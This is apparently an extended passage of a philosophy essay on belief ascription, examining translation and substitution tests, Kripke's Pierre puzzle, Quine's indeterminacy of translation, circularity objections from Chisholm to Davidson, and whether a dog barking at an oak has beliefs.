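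The defender, however, should explain why a subject's lack of a sentence makes a belief report about it false. Suppose an optician shows a letter chart to a child who has not learned the alphabet. The child cannot name even the largest letter, but the optician does not conclude that the child is blind. She switches to pictures because the chart is the wrong instrument. An adult who knows the alphabet and misreads the largest letter has failed the test. Lois is like this adult. She understands the sentence "Clark Kent is strong" and rejects it, so the de dicto report that she believes Clark Kent is strong is false. The dog is like the child, because it has never had the chance to accept or reject a sentence.

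The translation test as first stated covers every subject, with or without a language. A restricted version would apply the same condition only to subjects that have a language, so it would not apply to dogs.

The evidence supports the translation test only when it is restricted to speakers. Kripke's principles linking assent to belief concern competent speakers, as do the examples of Lois and Caesar. Extending the test to dogs would require an independent argument that only speakers have beliefs. If that argument succeeded, it would settle whether dogs have beliefs without the translation test. The restricted test also does not apply to the thermostat, so it cannot distinguish the thermostat from the dog.

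One might try to bring dogs within the test by considering what they would say if they could speak. *Two Concepts of Belief* uses a condition of this sort for foreigners: in one use of "believes", a report is suitable if the subject would accept it on learning the reporter's language. This works for Caesar, because he could learn English without changing his mind about Rome. But a dog that could discuss cats and oaks in English would have a very different mind from the dog under the tree, so its answers would tell us little about what the actual dog believes. (Philosophers who posit an inner language of thought would say that the dog already has something to translate, but nobody can consult it in the way we consult Caesar's Latin.)

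### Church's argument

In 1950 the American logician Alonzo Church used translation to test whether two sentences have the same meaning, not whether a belief report is correct. He was criticising theories that analyse belief as a relation to sentences. *A sentential theory* (1992) lists his criticism among the standard objections to such theories and calls it "Langford and Church's translation test", after C. H. Langford, whom Church credited.

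Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, gives a compact version, which we can apply to Lois. Compare these two sentences:

- Lois believes that there are unicorns.
- Lois believes the proposition that "There are unicorns" means in English.

The two sentences differ in meaning, though they may look like long and short ways to make the same claim. A translator who puts the first into German translates all of it. The second mentions a particular English sentence, so those English words have to stay in the German version. A German who knows no English learns from the first translation that Lois believes in unicorns, but from the second only that she believes whatever some foreign sentence means. If the two English sentences meant the same, faithful translations of them would also mean the same, but these translations do not.

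The argument also applies to the translation test, if someone offers the test as an account of what belief reports mean. On that account, "Caesar believed that Rome was a city" means that Caesar was disposed to use a sentence that translates the English words "Rome was a city". But a German historian who doesn't understand those English words could know what Caesar believed without knowing that he was disposed to use a sentence that translates them, so a claim about Caesar's beliefs is not partly a claim about English.

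Quine accepted Church's point about meaning and thought it did little harm. His version of a belief report related a subject to a sentence, and he claimed only that it had the same truth value as the ordinary report. He noted that the same reasoning shows that "There are unicorns" differs in meaning from "'There are unicorns' is true in English", though nobody expects one to be true without the other. He was more troubled by the need to mention languages, since it is unclear when we have one language and when two. A defender of the translation test could likewise present it as a condition on truth rather than an account of meaning. This is consistent, but the defender can then no longer argue that dogs lack beliefs simply because of what "believes" means.

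Church returned to translation in 1954, in reply to the philosopher Benson Mates, and his argument raises a difficulty for the repaired version of Olafson's criterion. Mates had asked whether synonyms can always be exchanged in belief reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* explains Church's answer through his example of "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days". German has no single word for a fortnight, so both expressions have the same German translation. If an English report says that Mates doubts something about fortnights but not about periods of fourteen days, its German translation contradicts itself. Church concluded that Mates had no such doubt and must have been doubting a claim about the words instead.

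Suppose the subject is a German speaker, and A and B are "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days". Then A\* and B\* are the same German expression, and anyone who understands it knows that it is equivalent to itself. Olafson's second condition therefore holds automatically, but it does not hold for an English speaker who thinks a fortnight lasts ten days. So whether the criterion permits the swap depends on the size of the subject's vocabulary, which seems strange.

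Church would answer that there is no difference in belief, because "fortnight" is merely an abbreviation. He remarked that German is no worse for lacking the word than for lacking a word for a period of fifty-four days and six hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him on this point but concedes that he never explained how someone who understands both English expressions could doubt the claim about words. The omission matters here because Olafson's second condition exists for people who use two equivalent expressions without recognising that they are equivalent.

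### Kripke's Pierre

Kripke described a subject whose trouble comes from having two languages. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a city he calls "Londres", sees pictures of its attractive parts, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating from French. He sincerely says "London is not pretty", and he never realises that London is the city he calls "Londres".

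The puzzle uses Disquotation, by which a competent speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence believes what it expresses, and the principle that a translation of a true sentence is true, which we can call Translation. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Pierre, a competent speaker of French, sincerely and reflectively assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. By Disquotation for French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true in French.
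3. By Translation, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true in English.
4. Pierre, who is now also a competent speaker of English, sincerely and reflectively assents to "London is not pretty".
5. By Disquotation for English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

So Pierre has contradictory beliefs, yet he has made no mistake in reasoning and could not discover the contradiction by thinking harder. Kripke writes that Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen" (quoted in Salmon, *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*).

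The result is worse if we add Converse Disquotation, which treats withheld assent as proof that the belief is absent. Pierre is not shy about his opinions, and he refuses to assent to "London is pretty", so by this principle he does not believe that London is pretty. This contradicts the third line, and the contradiction is now in the ascriber's own claims.

The derivation resembles the puzzle about Lois, but nobody has swapped one name for another. Kripke wanted to show that the absurdities philosophers blame on exchanging names can arise without any exchange, and he also showed that they can arise without a second language. Peter has heard of a pianist called Paderewski and, in other company, of a Polish statesman called Paderewski. They are the same man, but Peter thinks they are two. Since he doubts that politicians can play, he assents both to "Paderewski had musical talent" and to "Paderewski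 had no musical talent", and it follows from Disquotation alone that he has contradictory beliefs. Salmon concludes that Translation is surely not to blame.

Pierre's case does not refute the translation test as a necessary condition. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" passes because its that-clause translates his French sentence, and "Pierre believes that London is not pretty" passes because he uses those English words himself. The contradictions arise only when we also treat assent as proof of belief, or refusal to assent as proof of its absence. However, the test does not help us decide what Pierre believes. The repaired version of Olafson's criterion has a further problem, because it refers to "the language used by the subject" and Pierre uses two languages.

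Philosophers who agree about everything Pierre would say still disagree about what he believes. Salmon keeps Disquotation, which he regards as almost true by definition, and rejects its converse. On his view, Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that it is not. Kripke, as Salmon reads him, prefers to treat the troublesome reports as neither true nor false. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre and some reason to think he has neither. Evidently, even a complete list of the sentences a subject would accept, with perfect translations, need not settle what the subject believes.

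### The indeterminacy of translation

Kripke's puzzle depends on the assumption that "London is pretty" is the correct translation of "Londres est jolie". Quine doubted that there is always a single correct translation. He imagined a linguist who must work out what people mean from their behaviour because no outsider has ever learned their language, a task he called radical translation.

In Quine's example, the linguist notices that people say "Gavagai" when a rabbit appears, so she translates it as "Rabbit!". The encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman* explains that the word might instead apply to temporal stages of rabbits, short segments of a rabbit's life. Pointing cannot settle this, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as the one a minute ago, since the rabbit would be the same but the stage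 would not. But first she has to decide which local expression means "is the same as". If she favours stages, she can translate that expression as "is a stage of the same animal as", and the answers will fit her theory just as well.

Quine claimed that this kind of adjustment is always possible. Dolan (1967) explains that, on Quine's view, evidence limits what a translation manual can contain, but only loosely. Two manuals can each fit everything that speakers of both languages are disposed to say and still give conflicting translations of infinitely many sentences.

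If this is right, the result of the translation test depends on the translation manual. Under one manual, "She believes that a rabbit is nearby" translates something the speaker would say. Under another, only "She believes that a stage of a rabbit is nearby" does, and nothing in her speech gives a reason to choose one manual over the other. In a passage quoted in *The intentionality of observation*, Quine wrote that accepting talk of belief and other intentional language at face value means treating translation relations as "somehow objectively valid though indeterminate in principle", and he expected little scientific insight from doing so.

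Many philosophers reject Quine's thesis. They may say that the simpler manual is the correct one, or that facts about the speaker other than her speech determine which manual is correct. The dispute bears on animals because people often suspect that a dog has no beliefs on the grounds that nothing about it would settle exactly which English sentence gives the content of its belief. If Quine is right, the same is true of human beings, so this lack of an exact translation cannot show that dogs in particular have no beliefs. If he is wrong because facts other than speech settle what a person believes, there may be such facts about a dog too.

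### Describing a state without translating an utterance

All these difficulties assume that a belief report should match the subject's words. A natural reply is that it need only describe the subject's state, in whatever words describe it well. In 1956 Quine used this reply to defend his own account of belief reports, on which a believer stands in a relation to a sentence but need not speak its language, or any language. We can treat a mouse's fear of a cat as a relation between the mouse and an English sentence. Quine admitted that this is unnatural but denied that it is therefore wrong, and compared it to describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise. That description can be accurate even though there were no clocks at the time, because the clock is our standard and not part of the current.

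Ordinary reports about human beings give this reply some support. *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* offers a way to apply it to Pierre. According to the paper, people usually express their beliefs only roughly, so we can translate Pierre's French sentence as "London is pretty" without having to report that he believes London is pretty. We could instead report that he believes London, meaning the parts he has seen in pictures, is pretty. This report is more accurate than the translation of his own words, and it does not conflict with his low opinion of his neighbourhood.

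*Two Concepts of Belief* goes further and accepts reports that the subject would reject. Suppose a student believes that all the philosophy teachers at the Université de Montréal are very good. One of these teachers may say that she believes he is good, even if she does not know that he teaches there and is not impressed by him. The paper calls this a "material" report and contrasts it with reports that the subject would accept. The example is strained, since the student might reasonably deny believing this. Berg's viewer, who says that Lois believes that Superman is a reporter, is a more convincing example. The paper also claims, more usefully here, that even the stricter kind of report, which aims to capture how the subject thinks, can be appropriate when the subject has never put the belief into words.

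Kripke anticipated the reply. He argued that we can describe Pierre's history and dispositions as fully as we like and still not have answered whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. This is true, but it is not clear that the question must have a yes-or-no answer. The Logic Museum, an online archive of texts in logic, reprints abstracts by two philosophers who would resist the demand for one. Graeme Forbes argued in 1994 that the puzzle concerns only the problems other people have in reporting a confused person's beliefs. Kent Bach argued in 1997 that a belief report can be true without specifying anything the subject believes, because the that-clause does not have to give the exact content of a belief. If Bach is right, a sentence can describe Pierre's state, or a dog's, well without translating anything in it.

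The reply therefore removes one obstacle to ascribing beliefs to animals, since a dog can be in a state that we describe in English even though it speaks no language. It does not show that the dog is in any such state, and its defenders must still explain what makes a description correct. "Clockwise" is useful for describing ocean currents because the water turns one way or the other, so calling a clockwise current anticlockwise is a mistake. Quine conceded that the boundary between believing something and not quite believing it is vague and obscure, but some descriptions of the dog are plainly wrong. If it ignores the shed and barks up at the oak, we have good reason to reject "The dog believes that the cat is in the shed". It is harder to say what would count against "The dog believes that the mammal is in the oak", and Stephen Stich doubted that any English words could give the exact content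 of a dog's belief. Someone who prefers description to translation must either find evidence for choosing between "cat" and "mammal" or settle for a de re report, in which we say of the cat that the dog believes it is in the oak.

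## The charge that the tests are circular

Ciecierski complains that linguistic criteria of intentionality take for granted what they are supposed to explain. This complaint is more general than his objection about creatures without a language, which concerns how many subjects a criterion covers.

The charge could mean that the definitions are circular or that the test itself is. Suppose a dictionary defines an acid as a substance that turns litmus red, and litmus as the dye that acids turn red. Someone who knows neither word can't learn from these entries which liquids are acids. But a chemist can still dip litmus paper into a liquid, see the paper turn red and conclude that the liquid is an acid, because the chemist can see the colour without first deciding what the liquid is. In general, a result is evidence for a state if it is more likely when the state is present than when it is absent.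 We can use it as evidence only if we can read the result without having already settled whether the state is present.

The charge of circularity combines four separate charges, which concern the choice of verbs, the wording of the criterion, the definition of meaning and the interpretation of speech.

### The list of verbs

Ciecierski finds counterexamples to all the criteria he examines. He concludes that a defender of the linguistic view has little choice but to say that intentional sentences are the ones that contain intentional verbs. Those verbs, in turn, are the ones we use to talk about intentional states. But the linguistic view was supposed to use the sentences to identify the states, so he judges this approach "circular and explanatorily futile".

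The charge of circularity applies only to someone who has given up looking for a formal mark. Chisholm stated his three marks in terms of what a sentence implies, and none of them mentions minds or relies on a list of verbs. He and his critics checked the marks against sentences they already took to be about minds, but this is no more circular than testing litmus on vinegar and soapy water, which are already known to be acidic and alkaline.

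The trouble begins when we let familiar cases overrule the marks. Sentences about contingency have the marks, but philosophers exclude them because contingency is not a state of mind. If we settled every disputed case this way, the marks would be useless. Anthony Kenny's criterion has the same problem. It excludes "John began to smoke" because we can paraphrase the sentence without "began". Ciecierski points out that we can also paraphrase "John knows that 2 + 3 = 5" without "knows", using "believes" instead. To keep knowledge in the class, Kenny would have to add that one of the verbs in the paraphrase must be intentional, and he would need a list of intentional verbs to apply that condition.

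This arises because we can paraphrase any intentional sentence with another intentional verb, which Ciecierski calls intentional circularity. "John believes that 2 + 3 = 5" becomes, roughly, "John takes the sum of 2 and 3 to be identical with 5". Oddly, he ends by listing intentional circularity among the notions that a better criterion might use. Perhaps talk about minds is distinctive because paraphrases of it always lead back to more talk about minds. This is close to Chisholm's claim that belief reports have no equivalent in ordinary physical vocabulary. But circularity alone would not distinguish talk about minds, since "possible" leads back to "necessary" and "ought" to "duty" in much the same way.

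A list of verbs is useless as evidence in the cases where we most need it. Suppose an engineer says that a thermostat "registers" that the room is cold. To decide whether "registers" belongs on the list, we would have to decide whether registering is an intentional state, so our answer would only repeat what we already thought about thermostats.

### "Knows" and "sincere"

Olafson's criterion permits swapping two terms only if the subject knows they are equivalent. Ciecierski objects that this relies on reports of knowledge, which we already know to be intentional sentences. The word "sincere" creates the same difficulty for the translation test. A sincere statement is, roughly, one in which the speaker says what he believes, so under the test a belief report is correct only if its that-clause translates something the subject would say when saying what he believes.

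This is plainly circular as an account of what belief is, but it is less objectionable as a way to sort sentences. To apply Olafson's criterion to "Lois believes that Superman is strong", we have to find out whether Lois knows that Superman is Clark Kent. We can do that without first classifying "Lois knows that Superman is Clark Kent" as intentional, just as a grammar book can use verbs when it defines "verb". If we later want to classify that sentence too, we will need another fact about what Lois knows, which we can usually get by asking her.

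We can often judge sincerity, too, without knowing whether the speaker holds the belief in question. A judge can ask whether a witness gains anything by lying, whether she told a friend the same story before the trial, and whether she acted on it at the time. To use the answers, he must assume some things about what else she believes and wants, but he need not assume that she believes her testimony. The circularity would undermine the evidence only if we could not judge a subject's sincerity without already knowing whether it holds the belief that its statement is supposed to reveal.

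### Karl and the fox

Some philosophers hoped to do without intentional vocabulary by defining belief in terms of speech. A. J. Ayer took this approach in his inaugural lecture, *Thinking and Meaning*. According to Chisholm, Ayer proposed that a man believes that there are unicorns if, among other things, he is disposed to utter sentences containing words that refer to unicorns.

Chisholm replies that "refers to" is itself intentional. "In German, *Einhorn* refers to unicorns" does not imply that there are unicorns or that there are none, and neither does its denial, so the sentence has the existence mark. He also does not think that written and spoken words refer to things by themselves. *Einhorn* refers to unicorns because German speakers use it to refer to them, and using a word in that way seems to involve having thoughts about unicorns. Ayer's definition would succeed only if someone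 could say what reference is without mentioning thoughts.

Rudolf Carnap, a leading figure in logical empiricism, had offered a definition in 1955 that might have done this. He called the condition a thing must meet for a word to apply to it the word's intension. He defined the intension of a predicate "Q" for a speaker X as the general condition that an object must fulfil for X to be willing to ascribe "Q" to it. Carnap did not define "ascribe", so Chisholm supplied a definition in Carnap's spirit, on which X ascribes "Q" to an object if X answers yes to the question "Q?" in its presence.

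Chisholm then considers Karl, a German speaker. The definition ought to imply that an object fulfils the intension of Karl's word *Hund* if and only if it is a dog. But suppose Karl sees a fox and takes it for a dog. If we ask him "Hund?", he says yes, so by the definition the fox fulfils the intension of *Hund*, even though Karl is mistaken about the animal and his word does not mean anything that includes foxes.

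Counting only the condition that objects fulfil more often than not when Karl says yes does not fully repair the definition, because all his answers to a question could be mistaken. Suppose this was the only time Karl ever met a fox. He would have said no to "Fuchs?", so under the revised definition a fox would not fulfil the intension of *Fuchs* ("fox"). If Karl also believes in unicorns, and his only supposed sighting of one was really of a horse, horses would fulfil the intension of *Einhorn* ("unicorn").

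A defender of Carnap could count what Karl would say in good light and at close range, even if he never gets the chance. This solves the fox case, but suppose a friend has persuaded Karl that the local zoo disguises its foxes as dogs. Shown a real dog there at close range, Karl will say no to "Hund?", though he means by the word what every other German speaker means. To exclude this case, we have to stipulate that Karl has no misleading beliefs about what he sees.

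Chisholm himself suggests that the intension of *Hund* is the condition that Karl must *believe* an object to fulfil before he will ascribe the word to it. This gives the right results, but it defines meaning in terms of belief, so defining belief in terms of meaning would then be circular. Carnap conceded in a reply to Chisholm that one should define "designates" in terms of "believes".

### Jones and his aunt

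A definition that relied on behaviour other than speech would not have to appeal to meaning and might apply to dogs as well. Psychologists had often proposed that a bell is a sign of food for a dog if its effects on the dog are similar to those of food. Chisholm asks how similar the effects must be. If they need only have something in common, every stimulus is a sign of every other, since all stimuli cause some neural activity. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it is a sign of food only if the dog starts to eat it. And if the bell must have effects that only food can have, only food can be a sign of food.

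Hans Reichenbach proposed that a person takes something to be a dog if he is in a bodily state that he is in whenever a dog stimulates his senses. Being alive is such a state, so everyone alive would be taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach then required the person to have all the neural properties that he must have whenever a dog stimulates his senses. As Chisholm observes, it follows that anyone whose senses are stimulated by a dog takes it for a dog, so a person could never mistake a dog for a fox, though he could still mistake a fox for a dog.

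Expectation looked more promising, because an expectation can come true or be disappointed, and both of these may have visible effects. Chisholm considers a definition on which to expect an event E is to have a body in some state, *b*, that meets at least one of these conditions:

- *b* would be fulfilled if E happened, and not otherwise;
- *b* would be disrupted if E failed to happen, and not otherwise.

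"Fulfilled" might mean that what happens reinforces the state, and "disrupted" might mean that the subject is surprised or shocked. Chisholm grants that these definitions may work for the dog that hears the bell, and that physiologists may one day describe the state.

He then applies the definition to Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Jones might meet her but take her for somebody else, and be disappointed although the expected event has occurred. Or he might greet a stranger whom he takes for his aunt and go home satisfied. To exclude these cases, we must add that Jones *perceives* that the woman is his aunt. But if Jones is at the railway station and believes he is at the bus terminal, finding his aunt there will surprise him, so we must also add something about where he believes he is. If he doesn't much care about his aunt, her absence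 may not disturb him, so we must add that he is *looking for* her. Even then, he may be able to satisfy some stronger desire and forget about her.

Each addition uses an intentional term, so the definition can't help anyone who wants to eliminate such terms. Chisholm concedes that we may be able to describe the simple expectancies of infants and animals without intentional terms, and that somebody may yet analyse human belief in terms of these expectancies. Until then, he says, there is some justification for accepting Brentano's thesis.

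The example of Jones also shows why the definitions keep failing. An expectation's effect on what Jones does or feels depends on what else he believes and wants, so anyone who tries to define the expectation on its own will have to refer to other mental states.

### Chisholm and Sellars

According to Tsuchiya, in *Meaning and Intentionality*, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars agreed with Chisholm that we cannot translate talk of thinking and believing into pure descriptions of behaviour. They disagreed about whether to explain thought through speech or speech through thought, and debated this in letters published in 1958.

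Chisholm's later paper *The Primacy of the Intentional* illustrates his side with the German word *Pferd*, which refers to horses in so far as people use it to express thoughts about horses. He went further in the letters, claiming that "nothing would be intentional were it not for the fact that thoughts are intentional" (quoted in Rosenthal 2025, *Thought, consciousness, and the given*).

Sellars answered by distinguishing how things are from how we come to understand them. He accepted that thoughts cause meaningful speech and can occur without it, but denied that we must understand thoughts before we can understand speech. Marras (1973), in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, stresses that Sellars's claim concerns the "order of conceiving", not the "order of being". On this view, we form the concept of a thought by extending the concept of a meaningful utterance.

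Sellars used a myth about our ancestors to explain how this could happen. They speak and have thoughts, but don't know that they have thoughts. They can still tell what an utterance of "It is raining" means from its connections with other utterances, with behaviour such as running for shelter, and with the weather. Then a genius called Jones (not the man at the station) wonders why people say what they say. He supposes that an inner episode causes each utterance, and since he knows nothing else about these episodes, he describes them by the utterances they cause. The episode behind "It is raining" is an it-is-raining episode, which has something like the utterance's meaning but not its sound. Later, people learn to report their own episodes without observing their behaviour.

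Chisholm objected by asking whether these people wouldn't see, with a little thought, that their statements about meaning imply statements about what speakers think. Rosenthal replies for Sellars that the implication holds only once people have Jones's theory, in which utterances express thoughts by definition. The implication seems obvious to us now because we absorbed the theory so long ago.

Sellars's answer removes the circle if the people in the myth really can classify utterances by meaning without mentioning thoughts. The case of Karl, who called a fox a *Hund*, is a good test of whether they can. Sellars held that meaning involves rules, so he could say that Karl broke a rule for using the word and that its meaning has not changed. Rosenthal would rather treat such rules as summaries of very complicated dispositions, which we could describe without using the word "ought". Anyone who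 takes this view and wants to use Sellars's answer still has to say which of Karl's dispositions make up the rule and which are lapses from it, without mentioning what Karl believes.

The dispute has limited bearing on the translation test. Even if Sellars is right that we model our concept of thought on speech, his claim allows for thoughts without speech, so a dog may have them. And Karl's cry of "Hund!" is good evidence that he believes a dog is nearby, whichever of the two men is right about how the word got its meaning. Ayer's definition fails because of the circle between belief and meaning, but that circle does not make speech weaker evidence of belief.

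### Interpreting a speaker

Karl's word was good evidence because we already knew German. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could find out what a speaker means without already knowing the language. In the procedure that Gauker (2025) describes in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, the interpreter notes the circumstances in which speakers hold a sentence to be true. If German speakers generally hold "Es regnet" to be true when it is raining near them, she infers that "Es regnet" is true in German if and only if it is raining near the speaker. She then looks for a theory that assigns such a condition to every sentence of the language and fits as many of her observations as possible. She may have to give up some earlier hypotheses to keep the theory simple.

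The procedure relies on what Davidson called the principle of charity, which includes the assumption that speakers are generally right about their surroundings. The interpreter could not begin without this assumption, because she observes only which sentences a speaker holds true, and that depends on both what the sentences mean and what he believes. When Karl says "Hund" of the fox, the word may mean "dog" and he may be mistaken, or it may apply to foxes too and he may be right. If she knew either what he meant or what he believed, she could work out the other.

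This is a circle in the evidence, so it threatens the translation test more directly than a circular definition would. It resembles an equation with two unknowns. We can't work out *x* from *x* + *y* = 10 alone, but if we also learn that *x* − *y* = 4, we know that *x* is 7 and *y* is 3. Further observations can help the interpreter in the same way. If Karl steps closer, looks startled, and says "Kein Hund, ein Fuchs!", the hypothesis that *Hund* means "dog" and that he made a mistake fits his behaviour much better than the alternative. Observations can rule out some solutions, though Quine would deny that they ever leave only one.

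The interpreter may also need to know more about the situation than about the language. In Gauker's example, a German speaker says that praying before meals is a certain family's *Gewohnheit*, which can mean a habit or a custom. The right translation depends on exactly what the family does. So we need judgement, not just a dictionary, to decide whether to report that the speaker believes it is their habit or their custom.

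Charity causes a more serious difficulty when we don't know whether the subject has beliefs at all, because an interpreter who assumes that a speaker is mostly right has assumed that the speaker has beliefs. Suppose a parrot has picked up the phrase "It's raining" and squawks it most often in wet weather. Someone who applies Davidson's procedure to the parrot will find that it has beliefs about rain, but only because she assumed from the start that it has beliefs. Her attempt still provides some evidence, because it could have failed. If the parrot squawked the phrase in all weathers, she would find nothing for it to mean. But success with a single phrase shows very little, since a simple association between a sound and a damp day would produce the same result. The interdependence of belief and meaning only slows the interpretation of someone like Caesar, whom everyone takes to have had beliefs,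 but it prevents a successful translation from settling whether a disputed subject has any.

### Brentano's moral and Quine's

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from Chisholm's claim that nobody can define belief without using other intentional terms. Brentano had held that mental phenomena differ in kind from physical ones and need a science of their own, and Chisholm took the failure of attempts to define belief to support a similar thesis. Quine, in his 1960 book *Word and Object*, agreed that intentional vocabulary does not reduce to physical vocabulary, but he concluded that it has no secure basis and that a separate science of intentional states would be empty. He did not propose that people stop speaking of beliefs in daily life, but he thought that a strict description of reality should mention the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms and leave out their beliefs.

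The circle by itself supports neither Brentano's conclusion nor Quine's. Brentano's also requires the premise that many belief reports are literally true, while Quine's requires either the premise that a term with no physical definition is unfit for serious science or his thesis that translation is indeterminate. If translation is indeterminate, so that no fact decides between two translations of what a speaker says, there may also be no fact about which of two beliefs the speaker has. That would be a reason to distrust belief reports even if someone found a way out of the circle.

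### Defining belief and desire together

Both conclusions start from the failure to define intentional terms one at a time. In 1929 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a way to handle several theoretical terms at once, and around 1970 the American philosopher David Lewis turned it into a method of definition. We write down everything we take to be true about the states in question, then define the states as whatever plays the roles described.

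Take a dog that has a belief, *b*, that there is food in its bowl, and a desire, *d*, to eat. A very small theory T(*b*, *d*) might consist of three claims:

1. The sound of food falling into the bowl puts the dog in state *b*.
2. Several hours without food put the dog in state *d*.
3. When the dog is in both *b* and *d*, it goes to the bowl, and when it is in only one of them, it does not.

To form what philosophers call the Ramsey sentence of the theory, we replace the names of the two states with variables and say that something fits them:

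∃*x* ∃*y* T(*x*, *y*)

In words, there are two states such that the sound of falling food produces one, several hours without food produce the other, and the dog goes to the bowl only when it is in both. Lewis then defines *b* and *d* as the first and second members of the only pair of states that fits this description. In his original version, the two terms name nothing if no pair comes close to fitting or if several pairs fit equally well.

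The definitions of the belief and the desire refer to each other, but they are not circular, because each mentions the other state only as "some state *y*" or "some state *x*". The rest of the vocabulary concerns sounds, hours and movements. Someone who had never heard of beliefs or desires could therefore understand the Ramsey sentence and look for the two states inside the dog.

The method also allows for error. Carnap's definition did not, and Reichenbach's let Karl mistake a fox for a dog but not a dog for anything else. If we play the hungry dog a recording of food falling into a bowl, the dog enters state *b* and goes to the empty bowl. It has a false belief, because the sound has put it in the state that normally plays the role described.

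Chisholm's example of Jones and his aunt now looks less like a proof that definition is impossible. Chisholm had to mention what Jones perceives, where he believes he is, whom he is looking for and what else he wants. Lewis would put all of these into the theory and replace each with a variable. In a footnote, Chisholm criticises a less complete definition, which R. B. Braithwaite suggested in 1946: a man believes a proposition if he acts in ways that would tend to satisfy his desires if it were true, and would not if it were false. Chisholm objects that some people have correctly believed that the water is deep below Niagara Falls, have wished to survive going over, and have acted in a way that did not tend to satisfy that wish. Presumably they also had false beliefs about what the fall would do to them. The example counts against defining a single belief without mentioning the subject's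 other beliefs. Robert Stalnaker avoided this problem by mentioning them in his joint definition of belief and desire.

Ciecierski himself uses Ramsey sentences when he asks how many kinds of intentional state there are. Roughly, two verbs stand for the same kind of state if the Ramsey sentences formed from the laws about them are logically equivalent. He thinks "knows" and "believes" probably meet this condition, since they play the same role in explaining what people do. He does not ask whether the same method could answer his charge that the linguistic view is circular.

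The method can answer the charge of circularity only in part. It doesn't help defend a list of verbs, because it defines states by their causes and effects, not by the grammar of the sentences that report them. It also depends on the theory we start with. A realistic theory of a dog's mind would need thousands of claims, most of them qualified by "other things being equal", and nobody has written one. A theory with only three claims is so weak that a simple machine with a microphone, a timer and wheels could satisfy it.

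The small theory also doesn't tell us exactly what the dog believes. We called *b* the belief that there is food in the bowl, but the three claims would be just as true if we had called it the belief that there is something crunchy in the bowl, or that the bowl has just made its noise. To find the best description, we would have to separate the food from the crunch and the noise, and see which of them the dog responds to.

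## Substitution and the beliefs of animals

### The dog at the oak

The dog barking at the foot of an oak comes from a story by the American philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs straight at an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it runs on to the oak, rears up, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Malcolm held that they have the right kind of evidence for saying this and are almost certainly right.

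The story is a useful example because the dog is wrong. The cat is in the maple, so its actual position can't explain why the dog barks at the oak. We seem to need a state of the dog that represents the cat as being in the oak. The dog also stops at the trunk and barks upwards, which a sceptic can't explain by saying that it merely kept running in the direction it last saw the cat go.

Davidson, in *Racionalne životinje* (the Bosnian translation of his 1982 paper "Rational Animals"), retells the story to dispute Malcolm's verdict. He gives two separate arguments that only creatures with a language have beliefs. In the first, which is about substitution, he asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. In the second, which does not mention substitution, he claims that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief. People often conflate the two arguments,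 but a reply to one may not answer the other.

### The oldest tree in sight

Suppose the oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Or suppose the cat climbed the same oak the last time the dog chased it. Does the dog think that the cat went up the tree it climbed last time? Davidson finds these questions hard to make sense of. His argument can be set out in five steps:

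1. A report ascribes a belief only if swapping co-referring terms in it could turn a true report into a false one.
2. The oak is the oldest tree in sight.
3. So if the dog believes that the cat went up the oak, this must differ from believing that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight.
4. Nothing about a dog seems to settle which of the two it believes.
5. So it is doubtful that the dog believes that the cat went up the oak.

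The report about the dog is as opaque as any report about Lois, and the argument does not depend on its grammar. Davidson objects that an ascriber who uses "believes" in this way relies on a distinction that corresponds to nothing in the dog. With a human being, we can usually find something that it corresponds to. If a policewoman chases a thief into the oldest house in the street, we can ask her whether she thought he had gone into the oldest house, and she may say she had no idea how old it was.

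The first step is the strong form of the substitution test, so de re reports are the obvious exception. For example, we could say of the oak that the dog believes the cat went up it. Davidson anticipates this and replies that a de re report only excuses the ascriber from giving a description that the subject would accept. It still implies that the subject thinks of the thing in some way, and he asks what way that could be for a dog. To think of the oak as a tree, he says, the dog would need many general beliefs, for example that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular one of these beliefs is required, but without any of them there is no reason to call the dog's belief a belief about a tree.

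This reply assumes that the only way to think of a thing is to bring it under a general description. A dog that keeps its eyes on the oak as it runs, and stops when it gets there, can somehow pick out that object from the others in the garden. Davidson would say that a creature can track a thing without being able to think about it. He may be right, but the oldest-tree argument doesn't show that he is.

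Roskies raises a different objection to the fourth step in *Davidson on Believers*. She takes Davidson to reason that beliefs are opaque, that language is opaque, and that beliefs therefore require language. As she points out, this is a fallacy unless only language is opaque. She adds that even if thought had to be linguistic, it might use an inner language of thought, which an animal could have without speech. Davidson's own argument is more careful than her version. He asks what could make it true that the dog believes one thing and not the other, and he suspects that only speech could. He doesn't infer this from the opacity that belief and language share. But her objection still applies, because at this stage he only suspects that language is needed, and he concedes that considerations of this kind point towards language without proving that thought requires it.

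### Whether belief requires the concept of belief

Davidson also has to deal with the success of ordinary explanations. We explain and predict what dogs do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and generally we have no better method. He answers with a heat-seeking missile. An onlooker who knows nothing about missiles may be unable to explain its path except by supposing that it wants to destroy an aircraft and believes that it can do so by turning as it does. The onlooker may be justified in saying so, and yet be wrong. Davidson allows that dogs behave much more like us than missiles do, and that for dogs we often lack the better explanation that engineers have for missiles. To show that we are wrong about dogs as well, he therefore needs to identify something that belief requires and that a creature without a language cannot have. This is the purpose of his other argument:

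1. A creature with any intentional state must have beliefs.
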